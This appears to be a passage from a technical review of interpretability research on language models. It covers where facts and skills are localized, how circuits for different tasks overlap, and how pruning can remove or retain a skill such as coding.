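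These percentages may understate how useful tracing is, because ROME's average scores were above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and goals, where success varied more. Across all combinations of method and goal, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. One of the goals was to erase a fact, so knowing where a fact showed up in the model was almost no help in choosing where to delete it.

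Editing one layer can change a model's answer even when other layers store the fact, because the residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs. Suppose layers 16 to 20 normally supply "Seattle". An edit to layer 6 can add a vector that favours "Paris" strongly enough to outweigh them, without removing anything they store. Hase and colleagues hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They didn't test this directly, and their largest model was GPT-J.

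*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found the same problem with a broader behaviour, answering questions truthfully. An earlier study had picked the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to random heads usually had little effect. This looks like good evidence that the 16 heads are special.

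Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using training that favoured true answers over false ones. Editing the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the output weights of all the heads, but so did editing many random sets of 16. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, 5 matched the full training, though none of the 5 was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The original heads had apparently stood out because the fixed vector suited them. A successful edit shows that a place can control a behaviour, but many other places may be able to control it too.

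### Several paths to the same fact

If many layers could supply a fact, more than one may actually do so. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the layers a model needs to recall a fact. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36, using 2,000 prompts per model that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

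They first find the layer at which the model has processed the name enough. To test a layer, they copy its output at the positions of "Angela Merkel" into all higher layers, so that the name gets no further processing. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the end of the path. On average, this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen.

Next, they check which of the layers up to that point are necessary. They feed the original vectors for "Angela Merkel" into a later layer and fill the skipped layers with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model answers "English", the jump was too long. The search takes the longest jump that works at each step and stops when the name needs no more processing. In their example, it jumps first to layer 4, because a jump to layer 5 fails, and then to layer 8.

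The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial token vectors as one step. About a third of Llama's paths and 79 percent of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. Most of Llama's paths are therefore unbroken runs of early layers, and the term "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen better.

The evidence for redundancy comes from a second search, in which the path could end at any layer. It found a different path for 80.1 percent of prompts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These alternatives were longer, skipped far more layers (about 6.5 and 10.4, respectively), and ended much deeper, on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. For roughly a third of prompts in each model, the researchers could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

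The final state of the name is often not enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues gave the upper layers only this state and filled all the earlier layers with activations from the other sentence, Llama failed on 44.5 percent of its original paths and Qwen on 56.1 percent. The earlier steps evidently also pass information to later words in the sentence.

The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the method. When the researchers filled skipped layers with the latest state from the path instead of activations about Bill Gates, path lengths hardly changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 rather than 13.9. They acknowledge that the model may not use the deeper paths in normal operation, and that these could be left over from training. The paths therefore show what the model can do when an experimenter blocks its usual route, much as backup heads do.

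The conclusion that the model stores each fact across several layers goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A layer may be necessary because it combines "Angela" and "Merkel" into one name, even if it stores nothing about the person's language. A layer is also a coarse unit. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 218 million weights, so a fact that needs five layers could still depend on only a few neurons in each.

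### Different parameters for different tasks

The other June 2026 study, *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026), looks at smaller units. It argues that language models often use different units for the same fact depending on how the question is asked, whereas a database looks up the same entry for "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?".

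They first followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, using six formats that included open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one store, a fact known in one format should also be known in any other format the model had learned. This failed in 47.9 percent of the 1,031 cases they could test. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3 percent, though a stricter threshold for counting a fact as known lowered it to 33.5 percent. A format counted as learned once a quarter of the facts were known in it, so some failures may only reflect incomplete learning of the format. But in the final 7B model, the pairing of fact and format still explained 23 percent of the variation in answers after the researchers allowed for some facts and formats being harder than others.

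They then searched four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters for the heads and neurons behind each pairing. For every fact and task, they trained a mask that marks each head and neuron as selected or not. Training rewards a selection for meeting four conditions:

- Zeroing the selected parts destroys the answer on this task.
- Restoring their normal activations recovers the answer when placeholders such as "xx" replace the subject's name.
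- Neither operation affects the same fact on other tasks, or other facts on the same task.
- The selection is as small as possible.

In OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the parts selected for a country's official language lowered accuracy on the intended task by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8 percent. Restoring the parts recovered 69 percent or more of the accuracy lost to the placeholders. In the 27B model, accuracy on the intended task fell by 10 to 93 percent and changed by at most 2 percent elsewhere. All these tests used phrasings that were not used in the search.

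The researchers had required the selections for different tasks not to overlap, but the selections remained almost separate without this rule. On average, two tasks shared only 5 percent of all the neurons selected for either. Multiple-choice tasks were harder to separate from the others than tasks that require producing an answer.

Elhelo and colleagues argue that a common store with a separate reading mechanism for each task cannot explain this. If the model worked that way, damaging the store would harm the fact on every task, and damaging a reading mechanism would harm every fact on that task. Damaging the parts they found had neither effect. However, the search penalized any selection that harmed other tasks, so it would have avoided a common store even if one existed. The results show that some parts serve one fact in one task, but they don't rule out others that serve the fact in all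 tasks. Wang and Veitch's random heads are another reason for doubt, because a search this flexible might find many different sets that pass the same tests. Elhelo and colleagues leave open how many such sets exist.

In another test, the model reasoned step by step before answering. The table shows how much accuracy Gemma-2-9B lost on questions about which country a landmark is in.

| Parts removed | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer |
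|---|---|---|
| Those for the task being tested | 20 to 72 percent | 12 to 30 percent |
| Those for whichever other task did the most harm | at most 8 percent | 11 to 31 percent |

When the parts a model usually uses for a task are missing, reasoning recovers much of the lost ability, but it also makes the model more vulnerable to losing the parts for other tasks. This is probably because the model restates the fact in several forms while it reasons, which uses the parts for several tasks. A longer answer also gives any damage more chances to cause a mistake, which could explain some of the effect in the second row. A developer who removes a fact and checks only direct answers to one kind of question may not notice that the model can still work it out by reasoning.

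### From facts to skills

The warning about edits also applies to skills, since Wang and Veitch demonstrated it with truthfulness, which must hold across many different questions. If changing a few heads improves a model's arithmetic, changing other heads might have worked equally well. The dependence on format probably applies to skills too. Bair and colleagues found a head whose removal ruined a model's score on a multiple-choice biology test but left its score on another science test intact, so a developer trying to remove a dangerous skill would need to test for it in several formats, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

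These methods are harder to apply to skills than to facts. Causal tracing needs a subject to corrupt and a short answer to measure, and a request to write a program has neither. Rank-one editing attaches one new value to one key, whereas a skill has to work on inputs that are new to the model. Meng and colleagues did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and Elhelo and colleagues tested only well-known facts with a subject, a relation and an object.

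A skill can depend heavily on a few shared components even if the facts it draws on are scattered, so findings about where facts are stored don't settle where skills are. A model needs the capital of Canada only when Canada comes up, so it can use different neurons for different facts. But every addition problem requires the model to fetch two numbers, and in Llama-3.1-8B the same two attention heads do this each time.

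## Circuits for different tasks and how much they overlap

The two heads that fetch the numbers for sums in Llama-3.1-8B are not specific to addition if other tasks depend on them just as much. Researchers check for such sharing by finding the circuits for several tasks and comparing them. If each skill has its own parts, the circuits for addition and English grammar should overlap little. Li and Subramani found that the circuits for quite different tasks share most of their heads and MLP blocks. Two other recent studies report that circuits for grammar are mostly separate from circuits for reasoning or arithmetic. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies divided the model into different units and tested the circuits in different ways.

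### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit's connections, or edges, carry one component's output into the input of a later one. Even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. Activation patching tests only one edge per run of the model, which is too slow for larger models, so researchers usually estimate each edge's effect instead. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which scores every edge at once.

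Like activation patching, the method needs pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. For subject-verb agreement, the clean input might be "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". A metric m, such as the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs, measures how strongly the model prefers the clean answer. The score of the edge from component u to component v is

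(z′_u − z_u) · (1/5) Σ_k ∇_v m(k).

Here z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs, so the first factor is the change in what the edge carries. The gradient ∇_v m(k) measures how fast m changes as v's input changes, and EAP-IG averages it over five points between the clean and the corrupted input. Suppose u's output is a single number that is 2 higher on the corrupted input, and m falls by an average of 0.1 for each unit added to v's input. The score is then −0.2, so sending the corrupted output along this edge should lower m by about 0.2.

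An older version of the method used only the gradient at the clean input. If m barely changes after small changes in a component's output but drops sharply after a larger one, that gradient is close to zero. The edge's score is then also close to zero, even though corrupting the edge would ruin the answer. Averaging the gradient over several points makes it likely that at least one of them lies where m is falling.

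The circuit consists of the edges with the largest scores in absolute value, because components that work against the right answer also affect how the model performs the task. Some researchers keep a fixed share of the edges, such as the top 2.5 percent, while others add edges until the circuit performs nearly as well as the whole model. The method can also score whole components or single neurons with a small change to the formula.

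### Two ways to compare circuits

The simplest comparison counts shared parts. The intersection over union (IoU) of two circuits A and B is

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits of 100 edges share 20, their IoU is 20/180, or 0.11. This is low but well above chance, since two random circuits that each contain 2 percent of a model's edges would have an IoU of about 0.01. Differences in size also lower the score. A circuit of 100 edges that lies entirely inside one of 400 has an IoU of only 0.25 with it.

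Faithfulness measures what a circuit can do. The researcher runs the model on the clean input, but every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted input. The score is

F = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted),

where m_clean and m_corrupted are the whole model's results on the two inputs. Suppose these are 0.8 and −0.6 for subject-verb agreement. If the model reaches 0.66 with only the agreement circuit intact, F is 1.26/1.4, or 0.9. For cross-task faithfulness, the researcher keeps a circuit found for another task instead. If the addition circuit gives −0.32 on the agreement sentences, F is 0.28/1.4, or 0.2, so it recovers a fifth of the model's performance. F can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer.

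Overlap between circuits poorly predicts cross-task faithfulness unless it is very high or very low. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compares two tasks in GPT-2 Small: naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" should be followed by "gems") and naming the country a capital belongs to. The two circuits had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.58, counting heads and MLP blocks. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, and some edges matter far more than others. The edge from the input to the first MLP block, for example, is often crucial.

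### An early case of reuse

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick describe the best-known example of two tasks sharing a circuit. They used path patching to find the attention heads behind both tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One was the Mary-and-John task. In the other, the prompt lists three objects with their colors, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them.

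The circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78 percent. In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has occurred twice, and mover heads copy one of several candidates into the answer. The circuits differ mainly in how other heads guide the mover heads. In the Mary-and-John task, three inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, and a fourth head directly lowers that name's score. In the color task, three other heads direct them to the object the question is about.

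GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colors but got only 49.6 percent of the questions right. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colors. When Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads and the fourth head to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent. The increase alone is weak evidence, because the researchers supplied the information about which colors were wrong. More convincingly, the mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colors and contributed about three times as much to the right color's score, as expected from the Mary-and-John circuit.

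Merullo and colleagues see this as evidence that models solve many tasks with a few general building blocks. Li and Subramani object that comparing related tasks can't show whether the tasks share a method or only the parts that every task needs. Merullo and colleagues did point to an unrelated task, choosing a year later than a given one, whose circuit in GPT-2 Small shares almost no heads with the Mary-and-John circuit. But they compared only attention heads, and most of the sharing that Li and Subramani found is between MLP blocks.

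### Consistent circuits or specific ones

Li and Subramani compared six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task and three multiple-choice tests, two of them on school science. The researchers ranked components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal whose total stays the same from layer to layer. The table gives the median consistency and the average specificity gap.

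| Unit | Scoring method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6 percent | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4 percent | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 percent | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5 percent | 26.8 points |

A model relies on much the same components across examples of a task, but it also relies on them for other tasks. The neurons it relies on are more specific to the task, though most of them differ from one example to the next.

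Circuits of whole components are not specific to a task because they overlap heavily. With EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. This overlap is almost unavoidable in Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. A circuit made up of a tenth of these has about 24 components, and 93.5 percent of them are MLP blocks because MLP blocks score so highly. Any two circuits must therefore share most of their components. Removing such a circuit disables nearly all the MLP blocks, which would probably ruin almost any task.

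The average neuron circuit in this model, by contrast, contains 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, less than 1 percent. The comparison between units therefore also compares large removals with small ones, which may explain some of the difference in specificity. When Li and Subramani drew neuron circuits from the top 30 percent of neurons on each example instead of the top 10 percent, the average gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

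For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separated the components in both circuits from those in only one, counting only components that ranked highly on every example. For every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most harm, and removing the task's exclusive components hurt other tasks at least about as much as the task itself. Removing the components exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks. This fits the evidence from attention heads that arithmetic depends unusually heavily on a few parts, although the 25 percent loss shows that removing them also affects other tasks.

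The neuron circuits aren't cleanly separate either. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 percent of accuracy on the multiple-choice tests. Removing another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26 to 31 percent. Under the definition used here, the circuits are therefore localized only to a degree, since removing one also substantially harms other skills.

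Features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons in Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which they were tested. Each feature is meant to correspond to a single concept, which could have made the features both consistent and specific. Their average specificity gap was 28.3 percent of a task's original accuracy, compared with 29.7 percent for neurons. Their average consistency was 17.3 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for neurons, and addition accounted for most of that difference.

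The Mary-and-John task shows how finer units, such as features, can be inconsistent across inputs. Removing the 256 features that recurred across the task's sentences left accuracy at 100 percent, but removing each sentence's own top features made the right name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence pattern, which all the examples share, while the features that pick out the name vary by sentence. A skill that works on many different inputs may always look inconsistent at this level of detail.

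The method used to find a circuit can affect which components it contains more than the task does. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching had an average IoU of 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. EAP-IG circuits also contain more MLP blocks and more components from early layers. Necessity, the damage from removing a circuit beyond that from removing a control set, averaged 0.56 for EAP-IG and 0.11 for relevance patching. The 0.56 may be too high, since some EAP-IG circuits include nearly every MLP block and leave too few for a control set of the same composition.

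### Grammar, reasoning and arithmetic

Many neuroscientists think the human brain has a language network, a set of regions that respond to language but not to mathematics, computer code or reasoning about other people's thoughts. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looked for a similar division in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It compared five tasks about the form of language with five that use language to reason or recall facts.

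Five tasks tested linguistic form: subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", choosing "never" or "ever", naming a category, and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The other five were the Mary-and-John task, the color task, remembering which box holds an object, choosing a year later than a given one, and naming a country's capital. For each task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. These circuits contained, on average, between 0.7 and 3 percent of a model's edges.

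The overlap between circuits gave little sign of a language network. The median IoU was 0.15 for pairs of form tasks, 0.11 for pairs of reasoning or recall tasks, and 0.11 for pairs with one of each. The Mary-and-John, color and box tasks overlapped more, with an average of 0.27, which agrees with the earlier result in GPT-2 Medium. Some of the overlap between the two groups might exist because the reasoning tasks are also written in English. But the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B for bare sums such as "25 + 3 =" also had a low but nonzero overlap with the circuits for form tasks.

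Cross-task faithfulness separated the groups better. The median was 0.11 between tasks of form and 0.14 between tasks of reasoning or recall, but between the two groups it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five tasks of form fell into one cluster. The division was even clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components and with single neurons. In the version published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, they take this as a sign that tasks of form share a set of mechanisms, even if no task needs all of them.

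However, a median of 0.11 means that the circuit for one grammatical task typically recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another. The results support a division between grammar and reasoning, but they don't suggest that grammar is a single part of the model that could be removed or studied alone.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compares language with arithmetic more closely. It tests three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B, keeping the top 2.5 percent of edges for each task. It has the advantage of varying the wording and the task separately. In Qwen3-8B, the circuits for arithmetic in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three") were nearly interchangeable. On the problems in words, the circuit for digits scored 0.53 and the circuit for words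 scored 0.57.

Kisako and colleagues also tested whether arithmetic and grammar share a mechanism for working out nested structure. One task is to identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and the other is to find the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for each task scored below 0.2 on the other task, while the two circuits scored 0.57 and 0.69 on their own tasks. From this and the generally low scores between the two domains, they conclude that language and arithmetic use largely separate circuits.

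The detailed scores are less tidy. These are the cross-task faithfulness scores for four of the ten tasks in Qwen3-8B:

| Circuit found for | Arithmetic | Subject-verb agreement | "He" or "she" | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| "He" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

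The arithmetic circuit is almost useless for the language tasks, but the language circuits partly work on arithmetic. They score 0.23 to 0.29, which is 38 to 48 percent of the 0.60 that arithmetic's own circuit reaches. The category circuit does better on arithmetic than on the other two language tasks. Without scores for random circuits of the same size, it is hard to tell whether these scores reflect something that arithmetic and language share or parts that almost any task needs.

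The pattern also varies between models. The separation was much cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where the three language circuits scored at most 0.09 on arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pronoun circuit scored 0.94 on subject-verb agreement, compared with 0.22 in Qwen3-8B. When Kisako and colleagues kept the top 5 percent of edges in Qwen3-8B instead, the broad separation remained. It became clearer when they used each task's smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85.

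### Why the studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing edges in one case and components in the other. Hanna and colleagues found that every MLP block belonged to the circuit of every task, which is consistent with Li and Subramani's results. Two tasks can use the same MLP blocks but different connections between those blocks and the attention heads. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that in GPT-2 Small, the circuits for even unrelated tasks had an IoU of about 0.25 or more for components, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 for edges.

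The choice of unit cannot fully explain the difference, though. Hanna and colleagues also found low overlap between most tasks when they compared circuits of whole components, while the overlap in Li and Subramani's study stayed high even for circuits of 30 percent of the components. The choice of metric may be one reason. Most of Hanna and colleagues' metrics compare a right answer with a wrong one, so a component that makes both more likely has little effect on the score. Li and Subramani used the probability of the right answer alone, which also rises when a component only helps the model produce the right kind of answer. Li and Subramani's tasks are also more alike in format, since half are multiple-choice tests. Nobody has tested how much either difference matters.

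Removing a circuit and keeping only that circuit can also lead to different conclusions about overlap in the same model. Suppose that every task needs the same MLP blocks, and that addition and grammar each need one attention head of their own. Removing the addition circuit takes out the shared blocks, so grammar fails along with addition, and the circuit does not look specific to addition. Keeping only the addition circuit preserves the shared blocks but disables the grammar head, so grammar fails again, but now the two circuits look separate.

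Li and Subramani's test is more relevant to a developer who wants to delete a skill and needs to know what else would fail without its circuit. Cross-task faithfulness is more relevant to someone who wants to keep only one skill. A low score shows, for example, that a model reduced to its arithmetic circuit would not be able to handle grammar. Removing that circuit from the full model could still damage its grammar.

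Zero ablation does not explain why Li and Subramani's component circuits lack specificity. Li and Subramani replaced ablated values with zeros, while Hanna's and Kisako's teams used values from corrupted inputs. When they repeated their tests with average values from corrupted inputs, Li and Subramani found a specificity gap for EAP-IG circuits of 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

All three studies used short tasks whose answers mostly depend on a single token, and none used a model above 8 billion parameters. Li and Subramani suggest that larger models might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific. *Weight Patching* (2026) gives some evidence from a slightly larger model, Llama-2-13B. It compared the most important heads and neurons for six kinds of instruction and found little overlap in that model, as in Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The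 models seemed to follow the different instructions in the same general stages, but mostly with different parts at each stage.

### What shared parts do

Counting the heads that two tasks share can overstate how much the tasks have in common, because each task may use a shared head differently. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined heads that help a model represent which task it should perform. For a given task, 73 percent of these heads were the same under two styles of prompting, and they produced the same output under both. Unrelated tasks often used different heads, and even a head that served several tasks could produce a different output for each.

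How much two tasks' circuits overlap may also depend on the tasks' subject matter. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Han and colleagues that tasks in the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, share more neurons than tasks from different domains. This is closer to the division Hanna and colleagues found than to a model with a separate part for each task.

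Using EAP-IG, Li and Subramani found 17 parts of Llama-3.2-3B that all six of their tasks shared, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head directs about three quarters of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that contribute little on a given input. Another directs about three quarters to the body of the prompt, mainly to whatever the task is about, such as the digits in an addition problem, the truth values in a logic problem or the names in the Mary-and-John sentences.

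A head like this may be useful because it isn't specific to one task. A model that learned a separate way of finding the relevant words for every task would have little to reuse on a new one. Li and Subramani suggest that reuse may help models generalize, and that in-context learning probably works because a model can apply the same retrieval operations to unfamiliar material. Reuse would also make models easier to understand. Merullo and colleagues point out that if every task had its own circuit, a complete list of circuits would be no simpler than the model itself.

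This argument is stronger for parts that perform a recognizable operation than for parts that merely keep the model running. Removing either kind would damage many tasks, so the specificity experiments cannot distinguish them. The head that finds the relevant words seems to perform a recognizable operation, but Li and Subramani did not analyze what the 14 shared MLP blocks do.

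## Pruning a model to remove or keep one skill

Most circuit studies cover narrow tasks with short answers. Pruning, the permanent removal of neurons or weights, can test a skill as broad as coding. A researcher can remove the parts of a model that matter most for coding and check what else it loses, or remove the parts that matter least and check whether it can still code. Neither is easy, because skills have turned out to be only partly separable. A skill that pruning seems to have deleted also often returns after a little retraining.

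### Scoring neurons against everything else

Selective pruning compares how active each neuron is on two collections of text, one that exercises the target skill and one that stands for everything else. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, score a neuron n by

Score(n) = I(target, n) / (I(other, n) + ε).

I is the neuron's importance on a collection, usually its average activation with the sign ignored, and ε is a small constant. Suppose three neurons have the following averages, and ε is 0.01:

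| Neuron | On code | On other text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1.8 |

To delete coding, a researcher removes the highest-scoring neurons first, starting with A. Neuron B is twice as active on code as A, but the researcher keeps it because it is even more active on other text. Neuron C is barely active on any text, and without ε it would score 20 and be removed first. To keep only coding, the researcher removes the lowest-scoring neurons first, starting with B.

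Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2 percent of a model's feed-forward neurons at a time, over 50 steps. After each step, they recalculated the scores, because other neurons can take over when some are gone, and measured how well the model predicted the next token in both collections. Plotting the loss of accuracy on one collection against the loss on the other gives a curve. If pruning harms both skills equally, the curve follows the diagonal. If the skills are separable, accuracy on the target falls steeply before accuracy on other text starts to fall.

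### Separating code from other text

Early experiments in 2023 reduced this curve to a single number, called separability. They plotted accuracy on code against accuracy on general text and scaled the area under the curve, A, so that the diagonal gives 1 and perfect separation gives 0 or 2, depending on which skill is lost first. Separability is |A − 1|. For code and general text, it was about 65 to 75 percent in the larger models (up to 6.7 billion parameters) and 45 to 65 percent in smaller ones. Python was much harder to separate from other programming languages, at 20 to 35 percent in the larger models and 0 to 20 percent in the smaller ones.

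Separability is calculated from an area that covers the whole course of pruning, including the late steps when the model is useless at everything, whereas a developer cares about the first few points of lost general ability. A separability of 70 percent therefore does not mean that 70 percent of the coding skill can be removed without losing general ability. The calculation also did not correct for how far random pruning deviates from the diagonal.

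Pochinkov and Schoots pruned OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, to remove its coding ability. When accuracy on code fell by about 35 percent, accuracy on general text fell by 5 percent, and when accuracy on code fell by about 80 percent, accuracy on general text fell by 20 percent. The pruning was clearly selective, but a 20 percent loss of general accuracy is a lot for a language model. Next-token accuracy is also a crude measure of coding ability. Much of a program consists of brackets, indentation and repeated names, so a model could still predict many of the tokens when it can no longer write a working program.

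The choice of component mattered too. The table shows, for each model, the largest gap in percentage points between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text. Attention neurons are the individual numbers inside attention heads.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
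| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Removing whole attention heads worked worse than removing either kind of neuron. This fits the finding that five attention heads account for only about a fifth of the coding score in Llama models, since coding may depend more on the feed-forward layers.

Pythia is the exception, and it is also the only one of the four models trained without dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread skills out, but they now suspect that it makes neurons more specialized. This is a guess, because only one model in the comparison lacked dropout and the models also differ in design and training data.

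### Entangled skills in a small network

It is hard to tell from such curves whether two skills share neurons or the scores poorly identify which neurons matter. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied the problem in small networks whose skills they had designed.

Their task is called compositional multitask sparse parity. The input is a string of zeros and ones. The first few are control bits, and each control bit that is on selects its own group of task bits. The network should output 1 if the selected groups contain an odd number of ones in total, and 0 if the number is even. Suppose the groups contain 101, 111 and 000. If only the first control bit is on, there are two ones, so the correct output is 0. If the first two are on, there are five, so the correct output is 1. Problems with one control bit on are called atomic, and those with several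 on are called composite.

The composite problems are very hard to learn directly. In one experiment, the composite problem was to compute the parity of 16 bits out of 64. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on this problem together with its four atomic parts, and 27 learned the composite problem within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks they trained on the composite problem alone learned it, probably because a network that already computes four small parities only has to combine four values. Networks with two hidden layers also learned faster than networks with one, even with about the same number of weights, which fits this explanation. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived, and that a narrow skill can often be learned from narrow data.

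The pruning experiments used networks with two hidden layers, trained on two families of problems. One family consisted of subtasks 0, 1 and 2 and their combination {0,1,2}, and the other of subtasks 3, 4 and 5 and their combination {3,4,5}. The two families use different input bits, so nothing in the task forces them to share neurons. The goal of pruning was to keep the network's ability to do {0,1,2} and remove its ability to do {3,4,5}.

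They scored each neuron by its effect on the loss rather than by its activity:

s = | E[ L(intact) − L(without the neuron) ] |,

where L is the loss on a problem from {0,1,2} and E is the average over many such problems. They then removed neurons from the lowest score up. Accuracy on {0,1,2} fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of further training on {0,1,2} restored it even in heavily pruned networks. They pushed the pruning as far as they could while still being able to bring {0,1,2} back to 98 percent. At that point, a little training could often restore part of {3,4,5} as well. Some neurons had high scores for problems in both families, so any set large enough to preserve one family also preserved pieces of the other.

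How often this happened depended on chance. Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with five network widths and five random seeds, which set a network's starting weights. In some networks, pruning for {0,1,2} reliably eliminated {3,4,5}, while in others the two stayed entangled. The same architecture trained on the same task can therefore end up with either localized or distributed skills. Similarly, a result from one language model might not hold if the same model were trained again, and hardly anyone can afford the extra training runs needed to check.

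### A penalty that gathers a skill into fewer neurons

Michaud and colleagues then tried to make the networks easier to prune. They trained them for another 10,000 steps on {0,1,2} alone, adding a group-sparsity penalty, known as the group lasso, to the loss:

R(θ) = Σ_g √( Σ_{i∈g} θ_i² ).

Each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron. Suppose a network has only two nonzero weights, of size 3 and 4. The penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5 if both belong to the same neuron and 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to different neurons. Ordinary weight decay, which adds up the squares, gives 25 in both cases. The group penalty is therefore lower when a skill is concentrated in few neurons, and it pushes the weights of a neuron that contributes nothing to {0,1,2} towards zero.

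After this training, the connections were visibly sparser, the networks tolerated much heavier pruning, and retraining could not restore {3,4,5} at any level of pruning. Some of the forgetting may come from the extra training itself, since networks tend to lose skills they are no longer trained on. Either way, the extra training created the separation, which was absent from the original network. Building such a separation into a language model from the start requires changing how the model is pretrained.

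### Keeping Python in a language model

Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, trying to keep only its ability to predict Python code. The loss on Python rose quickly even when they removed few neurons. The group penalty made this rise less steep but slightly reduced performance, and pruning without it and retraining afterwards was more efficient. For a given final size and amount of data, pruning followed by retraining also produced better Python models than training a small model from scratch or training it to imitate a larger one.

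The most telling result came from a control that removed components at random. At first, the randomly pruned models did worse than those pruned by score, but the gap closed with retraining. One comparison removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the model pruned by score had returned to the original loss of about 1.30, and the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. If the original model had a distinct set of Python neurons, keeping them should have given a lasting advantage.

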